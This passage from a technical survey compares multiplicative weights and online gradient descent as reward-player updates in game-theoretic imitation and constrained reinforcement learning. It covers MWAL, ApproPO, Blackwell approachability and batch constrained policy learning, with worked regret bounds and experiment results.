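| 5 | (0.643, 0.357) | A | (0.5, 0.5) | C | (1, 0) | A |
| 6 | (0.595, 0.405) | C | (0.5, 0.5) | C | (0, 1) | B |

Against A, feature 2 outscores feature 1 by 1, so MW multiplies the ratio of the first weight to the second by exp(−0.2), about 0.82, in each round. The ratio starts at 4 and must fall below 1.5 before the learner prefers C, which takes five rounds. OGD subtracts 0.1 from p in each round, reaching the tie at 0.6 in round 3 and 0.5 in round 4. Once the learner switches to C, the weights stop changing under both rules, because C gives both features the same score. MW multiplies both weights by the same number, and renormalising restores their previous values. OGD steps to (0.48, 0.48), and projection onto the simplex returns the weights to (0.5, 0.5). Lazy and greedy projection agree throughout this run because no weight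 reaches zero.

The table below shows the results after 100 rounds. The last column is the theorem's bound, v plus the average regret, with ε = 0 because the learner best-responds exactly.

| Rule | Policies drawn | Average gap played | Average regret | Worst-case gap of the mixture | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW | 5 A, 95 C | −0.106 | 0.036 | −0.070 | −0.064 |
| OGD | 3 A, 97 C | −0.103 | 0.021 | −0.082 | −0.079 |
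| FTL | 50 A, 50 B | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.400 |

For MW, the mixture's feature expectations are (0.62, 0.57). Subtracting them from μ_E gives (−0.12, −0.07), so the worst reward puts all its weight on the second feature. For OGD the difference is (−0.112, −0.082). In every row the average gap played and the average regret add up to the worst-case gap, as they must by line 2 of the proof, and the worst-case gap is below the bound. The bound is nearly tight for MW and OGD but very loose for FTL, because the learner there always replies to a lopsided reward and so gains 0.4 a round more than the game's value.

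FTL's average reward is nevertheless (0.5, 0.5), although FTL does not choose that reward in any single round. This average is optimal for the reward player, and a learner who replied to it would choose C at once.

OGD and MW move at different speeds for the same η, so the table does not show that OGD is the better rule. When the two features' scores differ by 1, OGD moves p by η/2, while MW moves it by roughly η·p(1 − p), which is at most η/4. With η = 0.4, MW also draws A for exactly three rounds and ends with the same mixture as OGD. In general, n early rounds of A leave the mixture 0.6n/N above the value, so both runs approach −0.1 at the rate 1/N. This is faster than the worst-case theory guarantees because the learner stops changing its policy.

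### One regret bound for both rules

Let u be any fixed reward. For both rules, each round satisfies

η(u·gₜ − wₜ·gₜ) ≤ D(u, wₜ) − D(u, wₜ₊₁) + η²G²/2.

The left side is η times the amount by which u outscored the reward played. The right side is the update's progress towards u, plus an error for the finite step. For OGD, D is half the squared Euclidean distance and G is the largest Euclidean length of any gₜ. For MW, D(u, w) = Σᵢ u(i) ln(u(i)/w(i)) and G is the largest absolute value of any entry of gₜ.

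For OGD, expand the squared distance from u to the point before projection:

‖u − wₜ − η gₜ‖² = ‖u − wₜ‖² − 2η gₜ·(u − wₜ) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of that set, so ‖u − wₜ₊₁‖² is at most the right side. Halving and rearranging gives the inequality.

For MW, the update formula gives D(u, wₜ) − D(u, wₜ₊₁) = η u·gₜ − ln Zₜ, where Zₜ is the average of exp(η gₜ(i)) under the weights wₜ. Hoeffding's lemma is a standard bound on such averages when the numbers gₜ(i) lie between −G and G. It gives ln Zₜ ≤ η wₜ·gₜ + η²G²/2, and substituting this into the formula gives the same inequality.

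Now add up the N rounds. Each distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last survive, and the last is not negative. Dividing by η and taking u to be the best fixed reward leaves

Regret(N) ≤ D(u, w₁)/η + ηG²N/2.

McMahan proves the corresponding bound for FTRL with any suitably curved penalty, replacing D(u, w₁) with R(u), so lazy projection has the same guarantee.

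In the small game, the best fixed reward for both MW and OGD is feature 2 alone. OGD has a distance term of 0.64, which contributes 0.64/0.2 = 3.2 to its regret bound. The actual squared lengths of its 100 vectors contribute another 0.34, so the bound is 3.54, and the actual regret is 2.1. MW has a distance term of ln 5, about 1.61, which contributes 8.05. The largest entries contribute another 0.22, so the bound is 8.27, and the actual regret is 3.62. The distance term makes up almost all of the bound in both runs, which shows that η = 0.2 is small for a game of this length.

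The best η makes the two terms equal. If D is the largest starting distance to any reward in W, then

η = √(2D/N)/G gives Regret(N) ≤ G√(2DN).

The formula requires the number of rounds in advance. If that number is unknown, the reward player can shrink η as one over the square root of the round number. McMahan shows that for FTRL, with either penalty, this makes the regret bound √2 times larger, but the bound then holds at every round. The same survey includes versions that set η from the observed vectors, which helps when most of them are much smaller than the worst case.

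### How the number of features enters

D and G depend on the shape of W and the size of the score vectors, and this is where the rules differ. The first case is the simplex with k features, each scoring between −1 and 1, with both rules starting from equal weights.

For MW, the distance from equal weights to putting all the weight on one feature is ln k, and G = 1, so the regret is at most √(2N ln k). For OGD, half the squared distance is smaller, at (1 − 1/k)/2, but G = √k because a vector with k entries of size 1 has that length. The regret is therefore at most √((k − 1)N), or about √(kN) for large k. With k = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the average regret is at most 0.037 under MW and 0.32 under OGD.

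Counting rounds is more informative, because the learner must solve a planning or reinforcement-learning problem in each one. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1 with 1,000 features, MW needs about 1,400 rounds and OGD about 100,000. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) sets the general version for games as an exercise. Against a best-responding opponent, MW comes within ε of the value after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of options, divided by ε². With only two or three features, OGD needs fewer rounds than MW. For k = 2, as in the small game, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes 139 rounds under MW and 100 under OGD.

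Now let W be the Euclidean unit ball, which contains all weight vectors of length at most 1, including those with negative weights, and suppose that every gₜ also has length at most 1. OGD started at the centre has D = ½ and G = 1, so its regret is at most √N, which does not depend on k, the number of features. Over 10,000 rounds, the average regret per round is at most 0.01.

MW does not fit the ball naturally. It needs two weights per feature, one for each sign, and the resulting vector must be scaled up by √k to reach every point of the ball. With an entropy-based projection to keep the reward inside the ball, the regret bound becomes √(2kN ln 2k). For k = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the bound averages 1.2 per round, which is nearly useless because regret on this ball can never exceed 2 per round.

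| Rewards allowed | Size of score vectors | MW bound | OGD bound | Least any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Each entry in [−1, 1] | 0.037 | 0.32 | about 0.032 |
| Euclidean ball | Length at most 1 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All entries are average regret per round for 1,000 features and 10,000 rounds.

The choice of rule should depend on how the features behave as well as on the shape of W. Suppose the rewards lie on the simplex, but the learner and the expert never differ on more than ten features at once. The score vectors then have length at most √10, and OGD's average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.032, slightly below the bound for MW. With 1,000 features, the two bounds cross at about 14 differing features.

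We also can't predict from the bounds which rule will do best on an ordinary problem. Farina describes regret matching, a rule that weights each option in proportion to its accumulated regret and has no step size to tune. Its bound on the simplex is √(kN), no better than OGD's, but it tends to beat MW in practice.

### What no rule can avoid

The last column of the table comes from two short arguments. On the simplex, suppose each feature's score in each round is 1 or −1, decided by a fair coin flip. The flips are unpredictable, so every rule scores 0 on average. The best of k features in hindsight scores higher by luck, and its expected total approaches √(2N ln k) when N and k are both large, which is also the upper bound for MW. For 1,000 features and 10,000 rounds, the expected total is about 324, or 0.032 a round. For any rule, some sequence of scores must give at least the average regret,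 so no rule can guarantee a regret below 324, and MW's guarantee is within about 15 per cent of the best possible.

On the ball, with three or more features, an opponent can always choose a vector of length 1 at right angles to both the current reward and the running total of its past vectors, so the reward player scores 0 in every round. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the total grows by 1 each round, so its length after N rounds is √N. The fixed reward pointing along the total would have scored √N, so OGD's guarantee on the ball cannot be improved at all.

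There remains the factor √k that OGD pays on the simplex. It could be an artefact of a crude proof, but two sequences show that OGD with a constant step really does incur it:

- One feature scores 1 in every round and all the others score −1. OGD moves towards the good feature at a steady pace, needs 1/(2η) rounds to arrive, and by then has a regret of at least (1 − 1/k)/(2η). This is the whole distance term of the bound.
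- Half the features score 1, the other half −1, and the halves swap after every round. OGD leans towards the half that has just won and is about to lose. If η is at most 1/k, its regret is ηkN/2, the whole gradient term.

Regret is high on the steady sequence when η is small and on the swapping sequence when η is large. For any η, regret on at least one of the two is at least ½√((k − 1)N) when N ≥ k. With the numbers above, that is 0.16 per round, more than four times MW's upper bound for any sequence.

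These are limits on regret, but a mixture can be good even when regret is high. In the swapping sequence, the scores cancel, so the mixture has a gap of zero under every reward, however much regret OGD has accumulated.

The arguments also assume that the reward player cannot predict its opponent's next move. When it can, predictive versions of FTRL and OMD do better, as *Optimistic/predictive regret minimization via online optimization* (Farina, 2021) explains. They add a forecast of the next score vector to the objective, so the gradient term of the bound depends on the forecast's error instead of the vector's size. If both players use such a rule, and each forecasts that the last round will repeat, the duality gap shrinks as 1/N. But the proof requires both players to move gradually, so the result does not carry over to a best-responding learner, which can switch from A to B after a tiny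 change in the reward. Curvature in the reward player's own objective also allows faster rates, even with plain FTL.

For linear scores and a learner free to jump, "equivalent guarantees" can only mean the same rate in N. MW, OGD and FTRL with either penalty all reduce average regret at the rate 1/√N, and no rule has a better rate in the worst case. The constant can be √(2 ln k), √k or 1, depending on how the penalty fits the set of rewards and the size of the features. The difference is negligible with two features, but with a thousand features on the simplex, the wrong penalty multiplies the number of inner-loop problems needed to guarantee a given average regret by about 70.

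## Multiplicative weights over reward features: the MWAL algorithm

Syed and Schapire applied Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights rule for large matrix games to imitation, and called the result MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning). The reward player runs multiplicative weights on the simplex, and the learner responds to each reward with a near-optimal policy.

### A matrix nobody has to write down

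In MWAL, each feature lies between −1 and 1 in every state, and the true weights w\* are non-negative and sum to one. The game can then be written as a matrix with k rows, one per feature, and one column per deterministic policy. With the sign used here, the entry for feature i and policy πⱼ is μ_E(i) − μ(πⱼ)(i), the amount by which the expert exceeds that policy on that feature. The reward player chooses a distribution over rows, and the learner chooses a distribution over columns, which is a mixture policy.

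This matrix has only k rows, but it has a column for every deterministic policy. Such a policy picks one action in every state, so a task with 100 states and three actions has 3¹⁰⁰ policies, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is far too many columns for a linear-programming solver. MW uses only the best column for given row weights and the k entries of that column. Finding the best column is ordinary planning with a known reward, which standard methods do without listing the policies. The entries are that policy's feature expectations, and we compute them by solving k systems of linear equations. The computing time for both steps depends on the number of states and actions, not on the number of columns.

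### The algorithm

The number of rounds N has to be fixed in advance, because it determines the factor

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / N)).

Every feature starts with weight 1. Each round then has five steps:

1. Divide the weights by their sum to get the reward wₜ.
2. Compute a policy πₜ whose value under wₜ is within ε_P of optimal.
3. Estimate the feature expectations of πₜ to within ε_F on every feature.
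4. For each feature, compute the score xₜ(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(πₜ)(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
5. Multiply the weight of feature i by β raised to the power xₜ(i).

After N rounds the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of π₁, …, π_N.

Step 4 shifts and rescales the score because Freund and Schapire's theorem requires losses between 0 and 1. A discounted total of numbers between −1 and 1 is at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so two such totals differ by at most 2/(1 − γ). Multiplying the difference by 1 − γ, adding 2 and dividing by 4 brings it into the required range. The added 2 has no other effect, because it shrinks every weight by the same factor and step 1 cancels that factor. MWAL is therefore the MW rule of the previous section with step size η = (1 − γ) ln(1/β)/4.

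β is below 1, so a weight shrinks most when the learner has done well on that feature compared with the expert. The demonstrations influence the algorithm only through this comparison. They play no part in step 2, because w·μ_E is the same whichever policy the learner picks.

The pseudocode shows that MWAL is a dual algorithm, since the weights it updates gradually belong to the reward. Swamy and colleagues (2023) list it as primal and put Syed and Schapire's names in the heading of their primal algorithm. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) describes it as a no-regret cost player facing a best-responding policy player, which agrees with the pseudocode, although the paper's introduction swaps the names of MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Taken literally, the "primal" label would imply small policy changes and little computation per round, but MWAL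 solves a complete planning problem in every round.

### What the theorem promises

Let V be the value of a policy under the true reward, v the value of the game and m the number of demonstrations. Theorem 2 of Syed and Schapire states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̄) ≥ V(π_E) − v − ε,

provided that

N ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))².

The total error ε must cover all the approximations:

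ε ≥ 3ε′ + ε_P + 2ε_F + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

One of the three shares of ε′ covers the reward player's regret. The other two cover the error from having finitely many demonstrations, which enters twice, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis. The planning error ε_P counts once, and the estimation error ε_F counts twice because the proof replaces the learner's true feature expectations with estimates and later switches back to the true ones. ε_H is the error from cutting the demonstrations off after finitely many steps. ε_R is the largest difference between a state's true reward and the best weighted sum of features. This difference can recur at every step, so the proof divides it by 1 − γ, and it affects both the learner's value and the expert's.

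With k = 100 features and ε′(1 − γ) = 0.05, so that ε′ is 5 per cent of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 8,290 rounds, each with its own planning problem. For that many rounds, β is 0.968, so a single round can change the ratio of two weights by at most about 3 per cent. A confidence level of 95 per cent also requires about 6,640 demonstrations. Even with perfect planning and features, ε is three times ε′, or 15 per cent of the largest possible value. Reducing ε to 5 per cent would take nine times as many rounds, about 74,600.

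The constant 9/2 is probably too small. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) gives the full proof. One step, which converts the regret on the rescaled score back into feature totals, divides by 1 − γ but omits the factor of 4 needed to undo the score's division by 4. With the factor restored, the same argument requires about 59,700 rounds in the example. The tighter MW bound from the previous section, with its best step size, requires about 14,700. Both numbers still grow as ln k and as 1/ε′².

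MWAL as described requires known transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version that estimates them from the demonstrations and sends the learner to an artificial dead state whenever it takes an action the expert rarely took in the current state. This adds an error of order ε, and the number of demonstrations required grows with the cube of the number of states.

### Where ln k comes from

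MWAL starts from equal weights, and the relative entropy from these weights to any reward on the simplex is at most ln k. The number of features, k, enters the regret bound only through this term. Going from 100 to 200 features adds ln 2 to the term, which by the theorem's formula requires about 1,250 more rounds. Going from 100 to 10,000 features doubles the number of rounds.

The maximum applies only when the true reward depends on a single feature. The proof bounds regret against any fixed reward u by the distance from the starting weights to u, so we can set u = w\* to bound the learner's shortfall under w\*. If w\* spreads its weight evenly over ten of the 100 features, the distance is ln 10, half of ln 100. Starting the algorithm from a good guess about the weights could shorten the distance further.

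MWAL can require a lot of computation even when it runs for few rounds, because every round evaluates all k features. Syed timed it on a 24-by-24 grid in which each feature marked one region. The running time grew in proportion to the number of features, from 14 seconds with 64 features to 130 seconds with 576.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar logarithm in a related problem. Their learner knows M reward functions but not the transition probabilities, and must return a good policy for each reward. In each phase it samples rewards to train on from a distribution, then multiplies each reward's probability by an exponential of the difference between an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well its policies do. It therefore trains more often on the rewards it is least certain about. The number of episodes grows with log M, whereas learning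 each reward from scratch would multiply the number by M. They also prove that the log M factor is unavoidable unless M is exponentially large in the number of states.

### How the learner can beat the expert

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm tries to match the expert's feature expectations, so it guarantees that the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the expert. MWAL's guarantee puts no upper limit on how well the learner does. The term −v is never negative, because for any fixed reward some deterministic policy does at least as well as the expert.

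In the small game of the previous section, −v is 0.1, the margin by which policy C beats the expert on both features. A learner that solves the game is guaranteed this margin whatever the true weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) describes the −v term as a kind of insurance against bad experts.

This guarantee requires every feature to have the right sign. A count of crashes, for example, needs a minus sign. When the sign is unknown, we can include both φ and −φ, which at most doubles the number of features. Syed proves that any solution of the game must then match the expert exactly on φ. A surplus on φ would be a shortfall on −φ, so the reward player would put all its weight there and the gap would be positive, which contradicts v ≤ 0. If we add the negations of both features to the small game, C has a gap of 0.1 under each negated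 feature, so the only solution left is the even mixture of A and B, which matches the expert.

Including one feature and its negation is enough to force the value of the game to zero. Suppose we add only the negation of feature 1. The even mixture of A and B is still a solution, but so is a mixture of five parts C to one part B. The second mixture matches the expert on feature 1 and beats it by 0.17 on feature 2. Both mixtures have a worst-case gap of 0, so they are equally good by the theorem's criterion.

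The solution also depends on the features' units. If a change of unit doubles feature 2, C beats the expert by 0.1 on the first feature and 0.2 on the second. The learner can then raise its worst-case margin from 0.1 to 0.125 by playing A one time in sixteen, which makes the two margins equal. Units don't affect exact matching, because a difference of zero stays zero when a feature is rescaled.

MWAL can run without an expert. Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, and the algorithm then looks for the policy whose value under the worst reward is highest. The required number of rounds is unchanged, and the error terms for demonstrations disappear. However, the zero point of each feature's scale now also matters, because the reward player compares the features' levels directly. When there is an expert, adding a constant to a feature has no effect because it cancels in the comparison between the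 policy and the expert.

### The driving test

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simulated car on a three-lane highway with random traffic. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 when the car was off the road and ½ otherwise. The speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds. One expert drove as fast as possible and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

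| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts' figures exactly, including the bad expert's slow speed, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-roads per second.

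MWAL clearly beat the bad expert, as the theory allows when one policy is better than the expert on every feature. The fast expert already drove at top speed, so no learner could do better under a reward that counts only speed, and the value of the game is 0. The theorem therefore guaranteed only that MWAL would do no worse than this expert. This explains why MWAL kept the speed and still had some collisions, but not why it had half as many as the expert.

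The run without an expert also did better than its guarantee required. The collision and off-road features never exceed ½ and speed never falls below ½, so any driver who hits nothing and stays on the road has the best possible worst case, even at the lowest speed. MWAL's policy drove at medium speed, probably because MW never reduces a weight to zero, so going faster when it was safe still increased the reward used in planning.

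This is a toy test, with three hand-scaled features and two artificial experts, and the published table gives no variation between runs.

### What the signs contribute and what the update contributes

Syed and colleagues solved the same game without any update rule. Their linear program has one variable for each state-action pair, the occupancy measure, so it avoids the enormous matrix. It maximises B, the smallest margin by which the learner's total on any feature exceeds the expert's. The resulting policy has the same guarantee as MWAL's mixture, including the −v term. The guaranteed advantage over the expert therefore comes from the signed features, and any method that solves the game has it, including OGD on the simplex.

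The linear program was also faster. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, Syed measured 11 seconds for the linear program and 2,321 seconds for MWAL. But the linear program needs an explicit table of transition probabilities, while MWAL can use any planner.

But the two methods returned policies of different quality. Syed built three driving experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and averaged the value of each policy over 10,000 randomly drawn true rewards.

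| Expert is perfect at | Expert | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

No learner can beat an expert on a feature where the expert is perfect, so the value is 0 in every row. Both methods matched the expert under the reward that counts only that feature. They differ in which of the many tied solutions they returned, and MWAL's were better on average. (Weights that sum to one could not produce averages above about 6.7 here, so the random rewards must have been on a larger scale, but this does not affect the comparison within a row.)

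Syed suggests that MW tends towards lexicographically optimal solutions. Such a solution makes the worst feature as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on, whereas a linear program may stop after the first. Syed proves that MW converges to such a solution if no two features tie at the optimum. In that case the last policy alone meets the guarantee after enough rounds, so no mixture is needed. The proof does not cover the fast expert in the first driving test, where speed and off-roads tie at zero. The experiments compare MW only with a linear program, so they don't show whether OGD, which can set a feature's weight to zero, would choose equally well among tied solutions.

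## Online gradient descent when the target is a set of constraints

Some tasks are specified by constraints instead of demonstrations. A robot may have to reach its goal quickly, keep its risk of a crash below a threshold and spread its visits over an area. Miryoosefi and colleagues' algorithm, ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization), treats such tasks as a game much like the imitation game. In the outer loop, the reward player uses online gradient descent (OGD) to look for a direction in which the learner violates the constraints. The learner then tries to do better in that direction.

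### Distance to the target as a game

At each step the learner observes a vector z of measurements, such as the time used or whether the robot hit a rock. The expected discounted total z̄(π) replaces the feature expectations. The learner seeks a mixture policy π̄ whose z̄(π̄) lies in a convex target set C, or as close to C as possible in Euclidean distance if no policy reaches it.

Suppose first that C is a convex cone, meaning that it contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. The vectors with no positive entry form such a cone. It can represent any list of upper limits, once we subtract each limit from its measurement. The polar cone of C contains every direction λ for which λ·x ≤ 0 for all x in C. If Λ is the part of the polar cone with length at most 1, then

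dist(x, C) = max over λ in Λ of λ·x.

To see this, let p be the point of C closest to x. For any λ in Λ, λ·x = λ·p + λ·(x − p). The first term is at most 0 and the second at most ‖x − p‖, so no direction scores more than the distance. The unit vector pointing from p to x scores exactly that. The learner's problem is therefore

min over π of max over λ in Λ of λ·z̄(π).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward −λ·z.

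The directions form part of a Euclidean ball because the distance is Euclidean. OGD therefore fits this game as MW fitted the simplex.

### The update and its guarantee

Let ẑₜ be the estimate of z̄(πₜ). The reward player's update is

λₜ₊₁ = the point of Λ closest to λₜ + η ẑₜ.

To project a vector onto Λ, we subtract its closest point in C and, if the result is longer than 1, shorten it to length 1. For upper limits, the subtraction replaces negative entries with zero. Zahavy and colleagues describe the method as using multiplicative weights, but the original pseudocode and theorem use OGD.

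Suppose a robot has a fast policy with z̄ = (−0.6, 0.4), which is 0.6 under its time limit and 0.4 over its risk limit, and a safe policy with z̄ = (0.4, −0.6). With η = 0.5 and λ₁ = (0, 0), every policy is a best response in round 1, so the learner can pick the fast one. The update gives (−0.3, 0.2), which projects to (0, 0.2). The learner now picks the safe policy, and λ becomes (0.2, 0). The learner then alternates between the two policies, and their even mixture has z̄ = (−0.1, −0.1), which is inside both limits.

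The learner's choice depends only on the direction of λ, since doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. The length of λ affects OGD because a step of the same size turns a short vector further than a long one. Here λ is so short that it switches from one limit to the other every round.

If no measurement vector is longer than b in any step, and each estimate ẑₜ is within ε₁ of the truth, then no ẑₜ is longer than G = b/(1 − γ) + ε₁. Miryoosefi and colleagues set η = 1/(G√N) and prove that

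dist(z̄(π̄), C) ≤ min over π of dist(z̄(π), C) + G/√N + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The term G/√N is the average regret, ε₀ is the learner's error in finding a best response, and 2ε₁ comes from estimating the measurements. With b = 1, γ = 0.99 and negligible estimation error, the regret term falls to 5 per cent of the largest possible total after 400 rounds.

The proof has a small error in taking the diameter of Λ to be at most 1. With two upper limits, Λ is a quarter-disc containing (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart. The bound is still correct if λ₁ = 0, because every point in Λ is within 1 of the origin. The pseudocode allows any starting point in Λ, and with the same step size a bad choice can make the regret bound up to 2.5 times larger.

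If C is bounded but not a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues append a constant coordinate κ to every measurement vector and every point of C, then use the cone generated by the extended set. If κ is the length of the longest vector in C divided by √(2δ), the distance from a measurement vector to C is at most 1 + δ times the distance from the extended vector to this cone. A smaller δ requires a larger κ, which lengthens the vectors and increases the number of rounds.

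Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, avoids the extra coordinate with the formula

dist(x, C) = max over ‖λ‖ ≤ 1 of [λ·x − h(λ)], where h(λ) = max over s in C of λ·s.

When the target set C contains only the expert's feature expectations μ_E, the bracket becomes λ·(x − μ_E). Imitation with rewards in the Euclidean ball is therefore this special case.

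### A policy that is good enough

If some mixture reaches C, its reward −λ·z̄ is at least 0 for every λ in Λ, by the definition of the polar cone. For each λ, at least one policy in the mixture must therefore earn 0 or more. So the learner can stop once its reward reaches −ε₀, without finding a best response. This resembles the expert-competitive response, with a policy that meets the constraints in place of the expert.

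The algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible if λₜ·ẑₜ exceeds ε₀ + ε₁. Otherwise it returns a mixture within G/√N + ε₀ + 2ε₁ of C. In practice, a reinforcement-learning algorithm may fail to find a suitable policy even when one exists, so Miryoosefi and colleagues call a problem "empirically infeasible" when the search runs too long.

The algorithm also stores every policy found so far with its estimated measurements. When λ changes, it can compute each stored policy's new reward as −λ·ẑ without running the policy again. If a stored policy is good enough, the algorithm skips the inner loop for that round; otherwise, it starts training from the stored policy with the highest reward. To maximise one measurement subject to limits on the others, it runs a binary search over the level required of that measurement, reusing the same stored policies throughout.

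### Steering an average into a set

The "approachability" in the algorithm's name refers to David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games with vector payoffs. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example. A player picks x and an opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x, y). The player wants the payoff to lie on the diagonal, where x = y. Anyone who sees y first can copy it, but no fixed x works against every y. But over many rounds, the player can repeat the opponent's previous number. The totals of x and y then never differ by more than 1, so the average payoff approaches the diagonal.

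Blackwell's theorem says when this is possible for a closed convex set C. For every half-space containing C (everything on one side of a flat boundary), the player must have a randomised action that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space, whatever the opponent does. The player then finds the point p of C closest to the current average, draws the boundary through p at right angles to the line joining them, and plays the action for that half-space. The next payoff lands on the same side of the boundary as C. If M is the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of C, the squared distance from C to the total payoff, scaled for the number of rounds, grows by at most M² each round:

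(t + 1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + M².

Here dₜ is the distance of the average from C after t rounds. The distance after N rounds is therefore at most M/√N.

Abernethy and colleagues show that any no-regret algorithm for linear scores can choose the directions in place of Blackwell's projection, and that any approachability algorithm can be converted into a no-regret one. The conversion may not preserve the best rate, a problem that *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines. ApproPO uses the first conversion, with a reinforcement-learning algorithm supplying the action for each half-space. Its setting is easier than Blackwell's because the environment is fixed and there is no opponent. A single mixture that reaches C may therefore exist from the start, and repeated play is a way to compute it.

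Shimkin shows that Blackwell's rule is FTL on the unit ball, even though FTL can have high regret. Suppose the target is 0 and the payoffs are −1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. FTL always points in the direction of the current average, but the next payoff has the opposite sign, so the regret grows by 2 a round. The average still goes to zero, because the running total just alternates between −1 and 1.

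FTRL with a quadratic penalty chooses the same directions as FTL but with different lengths. Length does not affect the replies, so both methods produce the same average. FTRL's regret is only of order √N, so its guarantee also covers FTL's average. If C has a smooth boundary, as a ball does, FTL itself has low regret while the average is outside C, and the distance from the average to C falls as (ln N)/N. A set defined by upper limits has corners, so it does not meet this condition.

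### The Mars rover test

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid in which a simulated rover must reach the opposite corner without hitting rocks. A random action replaced the chosen one with probability 0.05. An episode ended when the rover hit a rock, reached the goal or had taken 300 steps. The baseline was RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, which updates a penalty weight for each constraint while it trains the policy.

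Both methods had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. RCPO maximised a reward that penalised each step, while ApproPO had to reach a reward of at least −0.17. A second version of ApproPO also had to keep its distribution of visits within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 from the uniform distribution over the upper-right half of the grid, excluding rocks.

In averages over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the safety limit and came close to RCPO's reward after about 8,000 steps in the environment, roughly as many as RCPO needed. The second version also spread its visits more widely, a requirement that RCPO cannot handle. The comparison favours ApproPO somewhat, because its reward target was set just below the level RCPO had reached, so ApproPO did not have to discover what reward was attainable. The outer loop used OGD with momentum, which the theorem does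 not cover, and the experiment did not include MW.

### Prices that multiply

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, use multiplicative updates for a related problem. Their learner minimises a main cost F(π) while keeping each of m other costs Hᵢ(π) at or below a limit τᵢ, using only previously recorded data. The game's payoff is

F(π) + λ·(H(π) − τ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

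The multiplier λᵢ acts as a price for breaking limit i. For fixed prices, the learner again faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Le and colleagues cap the sum of the prices at B and add a dummy constraint, which is never broken, to take up any unused part of B. The prices then lie on a simplex scaled by B, and the update is MW:

λₜ₊₁(i) = B·λₜ(i)·exp(η xₜ(i)) / Σⱼ λₜ(j)·exp(η xₜ(j)),

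where xₜ(i) is the amount by which πₜ exceeds limit i, and 0 for the dummy. The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent, which would lower the price of a broken limit. A reward player that maximises the payoff needs a plus.

Unlike in ApproPO, the length of λ now matters to the learner, because it determines how much the limits count against the main cost. If the two players' choices have a duality gap of ω, the mixture satisfies

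largest violation ≤ (F(π\*) − F(π̄) + ω)/B,

where π\* is the best policy that respects the limits. A larger B therefore gives a tighter guarantee, but the number of rounds grows with B² ln(m + 1)/ω². Removing the cap would also cause trouble for FTL. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, the payoff can then be unbounded in the prices, and FTL would want an infinite price for any limit that the average breaks.

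Le and colleagues prefer MW because its regret grows more slowly with the number of constraints. This advantage is small in their car-racing test, which had only two constraints, on braking and on distance from the lane centre. The learner trained on about 94,000 recorded transitions, and the final mixture of policies met both limits while driving about as well as a policy trained without them. Their appendix gives an OGD version with Lagrange multipliers in a Euclidean ball, but the reported experiments do not compare the two updates.

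### What decides between them

The choice of update depends first on how we measure a violation. In *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023) recommend using the largest single constraint violation instead of Euclidean distance. The directions then form a simplex, and Dann and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of constraints k becomes logarithmic, compared with √k for ApproPO.

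But these bounds apply to different quantities. If 100 limits are each exceeded by 0.1, the largest violation is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance is 1. The table shows how many rounds guarantee each kind of accuracy for 100 upper limits, with violations between −1 and 1 and no oracle errors.

| Guarantee | OGD | MW |
|---|---|---|
| Largest violation at most 0.1 | 10,000 | about 920 |
| Euclidean distance at most 0.1 | 10,000 | about 92,000 |

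For the second row, MW has to bring every violation down to 0.01. MW is therefore the better choice when each limit matters separately, and OGD is better when the combined distance matters. OGD also suits curved targets such as the rover's visit constraint. MW would need a weight for each linear limit, and it takes infinitely many linear limits to describe a ball exactly.

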